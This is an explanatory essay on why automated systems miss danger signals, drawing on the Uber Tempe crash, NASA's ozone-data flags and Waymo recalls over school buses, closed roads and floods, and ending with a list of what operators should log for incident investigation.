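On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's behaviour from the car's data.

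| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognizes an emergency but holds back braking |
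| 0.2 | Bicycle | The software sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

The sensors detected the woman in time. But whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was walking across the road, and treated her as a new object. The software also had no rule for expecting pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. Both problems came from design decisions by Uber's engineers, not from the system learning to ignore a signal.

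In the last 1.2 seconds, the system registered a signal but didn't act on it. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, and by then it couldn't. The human operator, whom Uber relied on in such situations, had been looking down towards a phone and started to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

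A separate safety system might have helped. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off to avoid interference between the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The Tempe crash is a poor example of an unforeseen warning, because Uber's operators regularly encountered people crossing outside crosswalks and trained for it. The NTSB report doesn't establish why the classification kept changing, so a learned weakness may have contributed. In Uber's simulation, later software avoided the crash, but Uber had changed several parts by then, so the simulation doesn't show how much each change mattered.

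### The ozone readings

NASA's software flagged ozone readings over Antarctica below 180 Dobson units, the standard unit for the amount of ozone, but kept them. Nobody had reported a reliable reading that low before 1983. In a popular story, the software threw the readings away as errors, so NASA missed the ozone hole until British scientists reported it in May 1985. Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, tried to trace the story and published a reply from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, who called it a myth.

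Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the flag existed because the software couldn't reliably process ozone values far outside the range of 200 to 650 units. The software interpreted each measurement using 21 standard ozone profiles, which scientists had built from earlier data and which covered that range.

NASA was months behind with its data, so it didn't process the readings from October 1983 until the middle of 1984. The team then noticed a sudden increase in flags and compared the readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole. The station had reported a normal value of about 300 units, but its readings were wrong because the observers had used the wrong wavelengths. In October 1984 the station sent new data, which agreed with the satellite. The team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference that December, five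 months before the British paper appeared.

Bhartia and McPeters were defending their own team's work, but the conference summary supports their account. Gavin Schmidt checked the story in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017) and concluded that the main problem was poor communication between research groups. Joe Farman, who led the British work, was more critical of NASA. In an interview that a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, Farman recalled that NASA had flagged something like 70% of the October data without anyone looking at it, whereas Bhartia and McPeters write that staff found the problem within hours. Both sides agree that NASA kept the data.

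The software flagged the signal rather than removing it, and people investigated, but a faulty second measurement delayed them. The limit of 180 units was a filter written by hand from past experience, not learned through training. The same could happen in the warehouse if a broken gas sensor gave a normal reading and the engineers dismissed a correct alarm about yellow.

### Robotaxis and school buses

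Since autumn 2025, Waymo robotaxis have repeatedly passed school buses that were stopped for children and had their red lights flashing and stop signs extended. The incidents look similar, but the records suggest they had several causes.

Waymo described one of them in a recall report for 3,067 vehicles, submitted to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove on too early. Waymo had designed its software to keep the cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off.

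These cars detected the bus and initially responded correctly, so the miss belongs under "not acted on". A conflict between two aims Waymo had built in caused the miss, and a change elsewhere in the software exposed that conflict. The report doesn't specify whether the new prediction method was learned or hand-written. Testing the priority rule and the prediction method separately might not have revealed the problem, which is a reason to test the whole system after every change.

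In another incident, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the worker wrongly replied "No". The car then passed the bus, whose stop signs were still out. These findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) are preliminary, and the investigation continues.

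In Atlanta in September 2025, the signal may not have reached the car. According to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, Waymo said the bus was partly blocking a driveway and the car couldn't see its lights or stop sign. If so, the failure happened before the model could represent the signal, and no change to the training would have fixed it.

Waymo finished updating its software in November 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA is now examining happened after that (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). NHTSA has not yet determined what caused these incidents, so we can't count them as any particular kind of miss.

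### Closed roads, floods and gates

Waymo's cars have also driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November 2026, California barred them from its freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives the state's reasons: three cars had entered closed construction zones on separate occasions, and another had tried to get around a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. Rivers's (2026) *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* reports that one of the recalls that followed covered cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals.

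The public records don't support the conclusion that these cars had learned to ignore cones and signs. An NHTSA recall notice describes cars that enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed, and a planned update that will detect and avoid such zones. The software may have failed to detect the closures, or it may have detected cones and signs without identifying the road as closed.

A recall over flooded roads is the most similar to the warehouse case. According to NHTSA, the cars may slow down and then drive into standing water. The slowing suggests that the software registered something but didn't respond adequately, though the notice doesn't explain why the cars slowed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, which covers an earlier recall over collisions with chains and gates, records that Waymo attributed the problem to how its software detected the object or how it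 responded. These are different kinds of failure, and the wording allows for either.

### What an operator would have to log

Incident records may make learned invariances look rarer than they are. When a hand-written rule discards something, engineers can find the rule in the code and often see its effect in the log. A network that has learned to ignore a colour gives the same output with or without it and leaves no such log entry, so investigators will miss the invariance unless they test for it.

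The following list is inferred from what the cases above left unresolved.

| Question | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Did the signal reach the sensors? | Raw sensor data from before and after the event |
| Did the representation contain it? | The exact software version, so that engineers can recompute the representation |
| Did a detector or danger estimate respond? | All scores, including those below the alarm threshold |
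| Did a rule discard or override it? | The name of each such rule and the time it applied, with daily totals |
| Did a person decide? | The question, the images the person saw, and the answer |

With the raw data and the software version, engineers can replay an incident and audit the network on that exact scene, for example by recolouring a yellow spill grey. If the network has removed the colour, they can test an earlier version, or one trained without recoloured floors, to check whether the invariance training was responsible.

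Daily totals of discarded readings address Farman's complaint that NASA's software sent no message about how much data it had set aside. A sudden rise in the total can be a warning even when each reading looks like an error.

A robot that misses a danger may not raise an alarm, so the company should save clips after every collision, skid, complaint or human intervention, in addition to the random sample from the robot's image log.

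The log should include successes too. In its recall report, Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the school bus fault but didn't state how many stopped buses its cars had encountered. Twelve failures would be a miss rate of 10% in 120 encounters but 0.1% in 12,000.
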